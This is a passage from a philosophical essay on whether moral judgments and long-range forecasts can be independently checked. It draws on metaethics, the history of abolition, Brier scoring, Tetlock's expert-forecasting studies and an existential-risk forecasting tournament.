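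Sliwa's main reply is that if I can't rely on my friend's moral judgment because I have no independent check on it, then I can't rely on my own either, for the same reason. The lack of a check therefore can't explain why it would be better for people to make up their own minds. Sliwa adds that requiring an independent check would rule out much testimony that everyone accepts. I can't assess whether other people see and hear accurately without using my own senses, and I can't assess a mathematician without relying on my own mathematical reasoning or that of people I trust.

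This is a good defence of asking friends for advice, but it is much less comforting as an answer to the worry about undetected moral errors, because it treats a friend's judgment as equal to one's own on the grounds that nobody can check either. If the whole town approves of slavery, a citizen is wrong whether he follows his neighbour's opinion or his own.

In a more useful example from Sliwa, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents have offered less than half the cost. The couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer, to pay more. They would otherwise have to find the rest of the money themselves, which gives them a motive for thinking it fair, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. The friend might make many of the same mistakes as the couple, but he doesn't share this motive, so he is like someone who didn't use the table in the example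 of the five engineers.

McGrath came to accept a version of this point. She agreed that the abolitionists had good reason to think themselves in a better position than their opponents, because money from the slave trade had probably skewed the opponents' moral judgment. No one has an answer key that shows money distorting moral views, but Sherman notes that people know it distorts other kinds of views and can reasonably expect the same of moral ones. People can therefore find evidence that a moral judgment is unreliable without first settling whether it is true. The evidence is limited, since someone who profits from a practice may still be right about it, and many people who approved of slavery never owned a slave. McGrath also asked whether anyone could name a current moral controversy in which one side plainly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias, though people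 on each side would no doubt say this of the other.

### Perception and memory

Sliwa's comparison with the senses needs care, because the demand for an independent check can apply to a single judgment or to a whole faculty. Perception as a whole fails this demand, because nobody can test the senses without using them. Memory as a whole fails it too. A woman who doubts whether she paid the rent in March can look in her account book, but she has to remember what the columns mean and that the handwriting is hers.

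A particular perception or memory can be checked against something that wouldn't go wrong in the same way. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Touch could be wrong too, but refraction doesn't affect it. A woman can check her memory of March against her account book, which doesn't depend on what she remembers now. Checks like these are good enough for daily life, although they all rely on the senses or memory at some point.

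Nobody can step outside moral judgment entirely, but that alone doesn't discredit it. The fair test is whether particular moral judgments can be checked independently, and here morality compares less well with perception. Someone who expects one more stair than there is finds out when their foot comes down, even if they never doubted the stair or asked anyone about it. It isn't obvious that anything in moral life exposes mistakes in this way.

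### Critics of art and better-prepared selves

Two other proposals for recognising good moral judgment don't rely on track records. The philosopher Julia Driver compares moral experts with art critics, whom people judge by how convincing they find their explanations. A visitor may see nothing in a painting until a critic points out that every figure is looking away from the dying man. He can then see this for himself, and may come to admire the painting because of it. Similarly, a moral adviser might point out to a citizen that the slave who "ran off without cause" left a week after his master sold his wife.

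In his essay on taste, Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which critics get a better test than this. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, somebody finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The key is independent evidence that the two men had delicate palates, but not that the wine was good. Similarly, the citizen can confirm that the master sold the slave's wife, and an adviser who notices such things is worth listening to. But how convincing he finds her conclusion will depend on his own moral judgment, and if he shares the town's mistakes, he may find a fluent defender of slavery more convincing.

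Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, starts from the common belief that we judge moral questions better after looking into them. Somebody deciding how much to give to charity doesn't usually trust her first reaction. She collects information, thinks about similar cases, asks whether self-interest is influencing her and talks to people she respects, because she expects to judge better after a month of this than she does now. Afterwards she can often say what was wrong with her first reaction, for example that it rested on a rumour or missed an important consideration. So she already accepts that her future self can be more reliable than she is on a moral question. Lohmar then argues that if her future self is more reliable, so are moral philosophers, because they have all the same advantages and several more, including training in argument, knowledge of the literature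 and colleagues who raise objections.

The argument shows that people can recognise better moral judgment without knowing the correct answers, by seeing that someone has removed particular faults. But removing those faults makes a person more reliable overall only if what remains is fairly sound. A slaveholder could spend a month preparing in the same way, reading the best treatises in his library, considering analogous cases such as the ownership of horses, and talking to other slaveholders he respects. At the end he too would say that his first view was naive and that he now sees considerations he had missed.

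Lohmar thinks philosophers are unlikely to have special biases strong enough to cancel the benefits of their extra reflection and debate. He also considers the possibility that the average person is so biased as to do worse than chance on moral questions, in which case someone who did better than average might still do worse than chance. He replies that people do at least somewhat better than chance. This is probably true across all moral questions, since most of them are easy, such as whether to trip up strangers. But it doesn't follow that people do better than chance on the question of slavery in a town of slaveholders, or on whichever questions people now collectively get wrong.

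### The vapour trail and the burning cat

If people can't observe moral facts or easily identify those who know them, they might still detect the facts through their effects. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that moral facts have no effects, or at least none that anyone needs in order to explain what people observe. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021), a set of course notes, summarises the dispute that followed.

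Harman compared two observations. In the first, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of her thought includes the proton, which knocked electrons off the gas molecules in its path. Droplets formed around the charged molecules, and light from the droplets reached her eye. In the second, you see some young hoodlums setting fire to a cat and think, "That's wrong." Harman said that explaining your thought requires the fire, the cat and your belief that cruelty to animals is wrong. The explanation does not require the act to really be wrong, because a person with your psychology would have had the thought anyway. In sixteenth-century Paris, crowds enjoyed burning cats on midsummer bonfires. They saw much the same thing as the observer in Harman's example, but had learned to respond differently.

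If Harman is right, a moral observation is not evidence of a moral fact in the way the physicist's observation is evidence of a proton. Street's argument about natural selection raises a similar worry about the evolutionary origins of moral judgments, while Harman's applies to a single judgment made on the spot.

Nicholas Sturgeon, a naturalist realist like Boyd, replied that people use moral facts to explain events all the time. They say that Hitler instigated the Holocaust because he was morally depraved, or that Midshipman Woodworth, whose job was to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped in the snow of the Sierra Nevada, behaved as he did because he was "no damned good". In his most ambitious example, Sturgeon asked why strong moral opposition to such an old institution as slavery first appeared in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and English-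 and French-speaking North America. He suggested that it was partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

Sturgeon also answered Harman's claim that you would have thought burning the cat was wrong even if it were not. He argued that the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. For it not to be wrong, the hoodlums would have to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat, and then you wouldn't have thought it wrong. So your thought depends on the wrongness. Harman could reply that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, whether or not one also calls them depraved. Sturgeon's answer was that Hitler's depravity consisted in having those beliefs and desires, so nobody can accept the natural fact and reject the moral one.

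That may be enough to show that moral facts, if there are any, explain things. It is much less help to someone who wants to know whether he has the moral facts right. A Parisian at the bonfire could reason as Sturgeon did. He might say that the entertainment is innocent because the victim is only a cat. For it not to be innocent, the victim would have to be a man, and then he wouldn't approve. So he thinks his approval depends on the entertainment being innocent, just as you think your disapproval depends on its being wrong. Each of you has assumed your own moral theory in the test and found that your judgments agree with it.

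Sturgeon admitted that a false moral theory would lead people to make false moral observations, and said the same is true of science. A physicist with a mistaken theory will misread her cloud chamber, but she can also see something in it that she didn't expect. In 1932 Carl Anderson photographed a track that curved like a positively charged particle's, although its length ruled out a proton, the only positive particle of that sort then known. He had found the positron without looking for a new particle. For an equally good check on morality, something would have to contradict people's moral expectations even before they changed their moral theory.

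McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, argues that Harman was wrong to assume that an observation can confirm a principle only if the principle helps to explain it. She agrees with naturalists that people can test and confirm moral principles out in the world. Outside morality, a falling barometer is evidence that there will be a storm tomorrow, but tomorrow's storm doesn't explain today's reading. However, people trust barometers because they have seen many storms follow low readings, and an observation used as evidence for a moral principle would need comparable support. Even if Harman drew the wrong conclusion from his examples, someone still has to find observations with that support.

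### Railton's mechanism

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) tried to describe how experience might show people that their values are mistaken. He set two conditions for any reality that is supposed to explain human experience. The first, independence, is that it is what it is regardless of what people think about it. The second, feedback, is that it can influence what they perceive, think and do. An external world meets both, since people's plans can fail in ways they didn't expect. Railton argued that facts about what is good for people can meet them too.

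His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill abroad and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to want clear liquids instead. If he drinks the milk, he feels terrible, but if he then happens to drink some lemonade because the bottle looks familiar, he gets better. After a few such trips he may come to want clear drinks when he feels like this, without having to work out why. His wants have moved towards his interests because acting on the wrong wants made him suffer.

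Railton thought that societies could learn in a similar way, with their norms moving towards ones that count everyone's interests equally. The learning goes in steps:

1. A society's norms neglect the interests of some group.
2. The members of that group live worse than they otherwise would, whatever the official doctrine about them, and become discontented.
3. They withhold effort, leave, protest or rebel, and this costs the rest of society something.
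4. If the group is able to organise, or if others depend on its cooperation, these costs put pressure on the norms.
5. The society revises its norms to take more account of the group, and the pressure falls.

Nobody in this sequence has to perceive an injustice as an injustice. Railton compared this kind of explanation with saying that a roof collapsed because its rafters ought to have been thicker. The "ought" helps explain the collapse because it refers to what a roof needs to carry the snow. A builder's confidence doesn't hold up a roof, and Railton claims that, similarly, a society's confidence in its norms doesn't by itself make a neglected group content to live under them.

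Resistance by people who are wronged is the closest parallel so far to the physical consequences that reveal a factual error. In a town with slaves, the slaves break tools, run away and set fire to barns, and the citizens have to pay for patrols. The citizens may misread this evidence, just as people can misread sickness caused by a contaminated pump. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that slaves ran away because they had a disease he named drapetomania, which explained the escapes without questioning slavery.

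A more serious problem is that the pressure a group's discontent produces depends heavily on the group's power and isn't proportional to how badly the group is treated. Spartacus and his followers did Rome enormous damage for two years, but after defeating them the Romans crucified about 6,000 prisoners along the Appian Way and went on keeping slaves. Repression relieved the pressure as effectively as reform would have. Powerful people also become discontented when they lose an unjust advantage. In the decades after the American Civil War, white Southerners used violence and new voting laws to take back much of what emancipation had given black citizens. Discontent among both freed people and white Southerners put pressure on the norms, and the amount of pressure doesn't show whose complaint was just.

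The historian Christopher Brown gives another reason to doubt that the mechanism is strong. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that many civilisations kept slaves, who periodically fought back. Yet no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery appeared until the British one of the 1700s. If neglected interests reliably corrected norms, we would expect several independent movements. Brown concludes that abolition was not inevitable. His account also suggests that Sturgeon's explanation is incomplete, since cruelty was common in earlier slave societies but did not produce abolitionists. The tendency Railton described could be real and still take thousands of years to produce a result, but a check that slow is useless to nearly everyone who needs it.

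### Abolition as an experiment

Most people now think the societies that abolished slavery learned something. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked how anyone could know this without assuming that current beliefs are the right ones. A defender of slavery could describe the same history as a decline. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that we can evaluate how the change came about. If people changed their norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She names two such processes, bias reduction and experiments in living, in which people try to live by a norm and see how it goes.

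According to a summary of Anderson (2015), the history of American abolitionism shows that traditional philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, largely failed against biases that came from racism and social hierarchy. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule and add that if he were by nature a slave, he would want a firm master. Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) offers one remedy, arguing that people are more likely to correct systematic moral biases when everyone affected can help to set up and interpret the experiments.

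Emancipation in the British Caribbean shows what such an experiment could reveal. Parliament's act took effect in 1834, and after four years of compulsory "apprenticeship" the former slaves were free to leave the estates. Planters had predicted idleness and bloodshed, while some abolitionists had predicted that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves. There was no massacre, but in Jamaica many freed people left the plantations or worked on them only part of the time, and grew food on their own land, and sugar production fell sharply. These results did not depend on what anyone had hoped, and they counted against predictions made by both sides.

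The results of abolition were open to interpretation. A planter who measured success in tons of sugar would have said the experiment had failed, while a family growing yams on its own hillside saw working less for the planter as a large part of what freedom was for. Anderson stresses that the freed people's struggle over the terms on which they would work was critical in shaping how societies understood free labour. Without the freed people, only planters and officials would have interpreted the experiment, and the fall in sugar production could have been taken as proof that abolition had failed.

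Anderson's emphasis on process helps, but it doesn't remove value judgments from the assessment, because somebody has to decide which changes in a process reduce bias. People who think that slaves' interests count will see giving slaves a hearing as an obvious improvement, while people who don't will see it as a new bias. Anderson can reply that the slaveholders' position looks biased by standards they accept elsewhere, since they wouldn't let a merchant be the only witness in a dispute over his own debts. This reply has some force because it doesn't assume that slavery is wrong. A slaveholder who rejects it must explain why the rule about witnesses doesn't apply to him.

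### Changes in the lives of people who take advice

In 2021 the philosopher Amber Riaz argued that a supposed moral expert could have a track record after all. Her proposal, which she calls Feedback, draws on Railton's early work. Suppose a woman advises her neighbours in a close-knit village, where people know one another's affairs well. She tells a man who hasn't spoken to his sister for years to apologise without asking for anything in return, and he does. Over the following months he sleeps better and his children get to know their cousins, while nothing else important in his life changes. The neighbours conclude that the advice was probably right. If a high proportion of her advice works out this way, the best explanation, according to Riaz, is that she has moral knowledge.

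This is a direct reply to Cholbi's argument. The neighbours couldn't have worked out beforehand what the man should do, so they still need the expert. Afterwards, they need only recognise that a reconciled family is better than a bitter one. Riaz accepts that this takes some moral reasoning, but says the reasoning is too elementary to make the expert redundant.

The track record would be much noisier than a weather forecaster's, because people ask for advice when things are going badly, and bad situations often improve anyway. Suppose that 60% of family quarrels mend within a year, with or without advice. A worthless adviser will then see about 12 of 20 advisees improve, and has roughly a 5% chance of seeing 16 or more improve. Among twenty such advisers, at least one will probably seem wise. The neighbours could reduce this problem by comparing her advisees with people who had similar quarrels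 and didn't consult her, though few villages are large enough for a good comparison.

It also matters whose lives the neighbours look at. Morality and self-interest often conflict, as Riaz recognises. An adviser who teaches her clients to hide their debts from their business partners may leave every client better off, while a witness who follows advice to testify against a gang may end up frightened and poor, though he did right. To use Feedback on such advice, the neighbours have to follow its effects on everyone and weigh some people's gains against others' losses. That takes more than elementary moral reasoning, and it becomes harder as the advice affects more people.

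### Seeing that a result is bad

Lonnie's stomach, the slave revolts and the reconciled family are evidence of a mistake only to someone who regards the results as bad or good. A critic can therefore object that these methods only check value judgments against other value judgments. People who disagree about everything else can agree that an overloaded bridge fell down, but observers who see a norm make people miserable will agree that it was a bad norm only if they already think those people's misery matters.

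Scientific observation also relies on assumptions. The physicist assumes a good deal about gases and magnets when she reads a track. Railton goes further and says that even scientific argument presupposes some system of values, since experience alone can't force a rational person to accept a theory. But this similarity isn't enough to show that moral judgment can be checked independently, because the physicist can test her magnet with equipment that doesn't depend on her theory of protons. For morality, the question is whether the value judgment used to interpret the result is separate enough from the judgment being tested.

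Moral judgment can often be checked independently, because the check may rely on value judgments other than the one in dispute. Suppose doctors disagree about whether it is right to lie to dying patients. Some think honesty will cause despair, and others think patients would rather prepare themselves. If patients who are told the truth are later found to be calmer, and their families say they were glad of the time, the doctors who favoured lying have a reason to change their minds. To interpret this evidence, they need only judge that despair is bad for the person who feels it, which was their own reason for favouring lying. A doctor who thinks patients have a right to the truth however they feel would not treat the result as a test of his view.

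Some of the judgments people need for this purpose are about as elementary as value judgments can be, such as that agony is bad for the person in agony, or that it is bad for a child to starve. Slaveholders accepted that whipping hurts and that parents grieve for children taken from them, or they couldn't have used whipping and the threat of sale to control anyone. But they denied that this pain counted for as much as their own, or managed not to think about the question. So the elementary judgments could take them only as far as "slavery is bad for the slaves". Looking harder at the suffering could take them further only indirectly, for instance if a slaveholder who had never let himself look found he couldn't stay indifferent.

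Elementary judgments also do little to settle disputes about how to weigh one good against another. If the city let parents pay for places at better schools, ten years of results would show how many children fell behind, but not whether the parents' freedom was worth that harm.

These methods work worst when those affected can't complain. Railton's mechanism depends on a group that becomes discontented and can act on it, and Anderson's experiments depend on affected people helping to interpret the results. Pigs in a factory farm can suffer and struggle, but they can't organise, strike or explain what people have overlooked. A human has to speak for them, and must decide how much their distress counts before saying what it shows. Infants and people with severe dementia are in a similar position, though they usually have relatives who will protest on their behalf.

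People who don't yet exist can't even struggle. If a generation buries poisonous waste in containers that will leak after four hundred years, those who made the decision will be dead before the harm causes any discontent, so nobody can put pressure on them. Riaz's neighbours wouldn't detect the error either, because every advisee who buried waste cheaply would have prospered.

Some wrongs, if they are wrongs, leave no one feeling worse. A woman whose family has taught her from childhood that she deserves no schooling may never miss it, and may even defend her upbringing. An observer could still compare her life with the lives of women who went to school, or ask her again after she had spent a year in a classroom. No such test is available if a landlord secretly reads a tenant's letters for thirty years and the tenant dies content, never having found out. The reading changed nothing in the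 tenant's life, so anyone who thinks the landlord did wrong has to think so without evidence of that kind.

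## Forecasts that resolve late, rarely or never

The tenant never finds out about the letters, whereas someone who bets on a horse finds out within minutes whether it won. Forecasts seem to fit the common view better than any other claims, because events happen regardless of what people expected. But careful forecasters state probabilities, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a probability was right.

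### How to score a probability

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may still have been right, because she expected three such days in ten to be dry. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it gives some evidence about the forecasts in between. If her rival gave rain a 20% chance, a wet day would favour her forecast over his by 3.5 to 1. To find out which of them is the better forecaster, people need many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

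The usual rule is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging, because each gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes.

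Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and giving higher probabilities to the days when it does rain.

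Suppose that events of some kind happen 70% of the time. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When an event happens they score 0.09 and 0.16, and when it doesn't they score 0.49 and 0.36. On average, the first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.22, so her expected lead is 0.01 a question. But on any one question she either gains 0.07 on him or loses 0.13, which gives the gap a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over n questions, the standard error of the average gap is that figure divided by √n. For the expected lead to be twice its standard error,

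√n = 2 × 0.0917 / 0.01 ≈ 18.3, so n ≈ 336.

After ten questions, the worse forecaster will be ahead about 35% of the time. Bigger mistakes take fewer questions to detect. If he always said 30%, about 21 questions would be enough by the same standard.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If someone forecasts the prices of 336 goods for the same month and a war doubles the price of oil, many of her forecasts will be wrong for the same reason. Her record then provides much less evidence than 336 independent questions would, just as five engineers who use the same misprinted table provide only as much evidence as one.

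### Forecasts that escape scoring

A forecaster who at 40 makes forecasts about events thirty years away will get her score when she is 70. Until then she can't use it to improve, and nobody else can use it to decide whether to trust her. She may not get a score even then. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, notes in a review of long-range forecasting that some precise forecasts are practically uncheckable, for example because a government agency no longer reliably measures what was forecast.

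One-off events are harder to score than distant ones. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, point out that forecasters get feedback from only one run of history. Nobody will ever know whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5%, there was a 28% chance of 25 years without nuclear war. Those peaceful years were therefore less than 4 times as likely under a negligible risk as under a 5% risk, and only about 1.3 times as likely as under a 1% risk. Yet a constant risk of 1% a year gives a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of nuclear war over a century.

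Insurers avoid this problem with house fires by pooling data from thousands of houses. To do the same for nuclear war, someone would have to decide which other events are similar enough to include, and people who disagree about the risk will probably disagree about that too.

Conditional forecasts are forecasts of what will happen if something else happens first. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting a nuclear weapon within ten years if it does. The other reverses the numbers. Both therefore give an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both would get the same poor score, 0.67, although one was wrong about the regime and the other about the bomb. Scoring the two parts separately would distinguish the two forecasters. But if the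 regime had collapsed in 1999, nobody could have scored either forecaster's conditional forecast about the bomb.

Vague wording can prevent anyone from scoring a forecast even after the event. Open Philanthropy's review cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. If the forecaster had said that population growth would "strain the world's resources", people could still disagree about whether it had.

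A clairvoyant could answer a well-written question without asking what it meant, a standard Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test. "Will India become a nuclear power?" would have failed this test in 1988, because India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but never declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Sometimes such ambiguity matters little. When the researchers rescored their own forecasts as if India had declared itself by 1993, the average scores stayed the same.

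Some forecasts change what they predict. If a hydrologist gives a town an 80% chance of flooding next spring, the town may raise its river wall and stay dry. She scores 0.64, although her forecast may have been excellent and saved the town. If a famous analyst gives a bank a 90% chance of failing within a month, its customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He scores 0.01, although the bank might have survived if he had kept quiet. In both cases the outcome is clear, but it doesn't show how great the danger was before anyone reacted to the forecast, which is what people wanted to know.

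### Tetlock's experts

Even when outcomes are clear and prompt, somebody has to compare them with the forecasts. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for 284 political experts over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions concerned the following one to five years. According to Tetlock and colleagues, specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies when they predicted changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

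The study didn't show that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, though commentators often summed up the book that way. Its findings are still a problem for the common view. These experts made factual claims about events that everyone could see, yet for years few people knew how poor many of their forecasts were, because nobody had tracked their accuracy. When events went against them, many experts said that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. Ayer observed that one can always defend a hypothesis by blaming something else when a prediction fails.

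The book had no data on forecasts beyond five years, but Tetlock had collected some separately. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a verified test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked another 34 people the same questions, plus 40 about whether borders would change or regions secede. The full set of answers could not be scored until 2022.

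The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" columns show the scores of a rule that assigned every country a probability equal to the observed frequency of such events, which no one could have known in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 years** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
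| **10 years** | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| **25 years** | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The specialists did better than the others on nuclear weapons, and much of their advantage came from picking the right countries. On average they gave a 72% chance to the developments that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. The specialists did no better than the others on borders.

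This is evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but there is less of it than the number of forecasts suggests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and even these three cases aren't fully independent, because Pakistan's 1998 tests came within weeks of India's and in response to them. The researchers also chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that their samples were small and that participants were rushed, with about a minute for each country.

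Studies of technology forecasts differ widely on how accurate long-range forecasters are. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a finding that about 38% of technology forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% when they looked further. It also describes a set of 18 predictions, 13 of which were right. It says that almost no assessments of long-term accuracy exist, and reports a suggestion that the consensus people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast's accuracy. That may be true for planning, but a consensus can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

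### The persuasion tournament

Argument might settle a disagreement when outcomes can't do so for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock works with, tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts, most of them on threats to humanity such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. The institute paid them for good arguments as well as for accuracy.

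The institute reported the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

The forecasters did not move closer together over four months of discussion, as they should have if they were treating one another's arguments as evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for support for what they already believed as the risk of being proved embarrassingly wrong fell. In line with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried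 everyone else was.

Some participants gave a more ordinary explanation in comments on the announcement. They had written to one another in comment threads, and one recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten what he had been thinking. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Better conditions might have produced more agreement, but people who agree about 2100 may still all be wrong.

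In a survey of the general public, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages, according to the same comments. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this. People whose forecasts of tomorrow's rain depended so heavily on the format of the question would soon notice from the weather that something was wrong, but they get no such feedback on forecasts of extinction.

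If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives to 2100, the superforecasters' 1% will score better than the experts' 6%, but by only 0.0035. Survival is about 1.05 times as likely on the lower forecast as on the higher one, so it would be very weak evidence about which forecast was better.

The institute tried to get an earlier signal by asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Predicting other people's opinions may take some of the same skills as predicting events, but it isn't an independent check. In the town with the lead, a citizen who knew that all his neighbours thought the pump was safe would have got a perfect score.

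### What three years revealed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, and individual forecasters failed to beat simply predicting no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because many individual mistakes cancel out.

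Mistakes that forecasters share don't cancel out. Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. On four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of these outcomes was AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Experts had given it a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also expected green technology to improve faster than it did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

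These results give little evidence for either side of the argument about whether to worry about AI. Those who worry can point out that the experts were less wrong about AI, and those who don't can answer that the experts tend to expect too much of new technology, as they did with hydrogen. But all four AI results depended on the same burst of progress, so they provide less evidence than four independent questions would.

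The institute also looked at whether the people who did best on the resolved questions tended to give higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to last, because nobody yet knows the answers to the long-range questions. Skill may not carry over to them, or it may carry over but 38 questions were too few to show who had it, which is plausible when the groups were so close together. Good forecasters may also disagree about 2100 as much as bad ones do. In any of these cases, people can't yet use the short-range scores to choose between 6% and 1%.

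One of the questions that resolve in 2030 asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of mental work) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Naming a judge solves the problem of vague wording, since Bostrom will either have affirmed it or not. But the forecasts are then about Bostrom's opinion, so they are only as good a guide to AI as his opinion is.

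### Late checks and short records

A defender of the common view can reply that a late check is still useful. In 2022, researchers could score what people had said in 1988 about Pakistan, but nobody could do the same for what people had said in 1988 about the ethics of nuclear deterrence. This is a real advantage, because late scores can show which methods work, and later forecasters can use those methods. But the scores come too late for anyone who acted on the original forecasts, and they are possible only if somebody wrote down precise forecasts and kept them. Until the fifty years are up, an error in a fifty-year forecast can be as hard to detect as an error that nobody could ever detect.

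Forecasters could avoid the wait if a good record on short-range questions were a reason to trust someone on long-range ones. People do differ in forecasting skill. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes an earlier tournament in which the best short-range forecasters were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics than the rest. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. Some of these advantages should help with any question, but others may not. Following the news closely helps much more with a question that closes in June than with one that closes in 2100.

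To prefer one group's forecast for 2100 because of its record up to 2025, people would need evidence that:

- the group's lead on short questions is too large to be luck, which usually takes many independent questions;
- people who lead on short questions have gone on to lead on long questions of a similar kind;
- the better forecasters give different answers about 2100 from the worse ones;
- the world won't change in ways that make their knowledge useless.

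Tetlock's nuclear specialists provide some evidence that a lead can last, because they were ahead at 10 years and still ahead at 25. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to these scores and projected that the specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after 50 or even 100 years. That is a low bar for rare events, since a constant forecast of 0% would also beat it. The projection is itself a long-range forecast, and nobody can check the 100-year part before 2088.

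Even a lasting lead in accuracy may not help people choose between forecasts. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the chance of nuclear war. For the next ten years, the specialists said 5% and the others 13%, and the specialists scored better because no war came. But for the next hundred years, the two groups' estimates were 40% and 42%, so it hardly matters which group people trust on the longer forecast. The specialists' better score also depends on a single outcome. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, they would have scored worse than the others, at 0.85 against 0.73.

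A question that resolves soon can test two views of the distant future only if people who hold those views expect different answers. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) therefore asked experts which near-term events would change their estimates of long-term risk, and by how much. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and some 0.12%, to find questions resolving by 2030 that would change their estimates most. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

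Trusting a moral adviser on hard questions because she got the easy ones right is like trusting a forecaster's long-range predictions because her short-range ones were accurate. But short-range forecasts can be checked against events. The Olympiad result counted against nearly everyone in the tournament, whatever they believed about AI. A moral adviser's answers can be checked only by the person testing her, who may be one of the town's slaveholders.

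People can also test whether forecasting skill carries over to longer-range questions. In 2030 the institute can check whether the forecasters who did best by 2025 are still ahead, and it can check again in 2050. No one will ever be able to test the moral adviser this way. But people who have to decide now how much to spend on preventing extinction can't wait until 2050. They may have better evidence of a superforecaster's skill at short-range questions than a widow has of her priest's skill at easy moral ones, but no one has measured how far either skill extends to the question they need answered.

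## Counterfactual and causal claims that no observation settles

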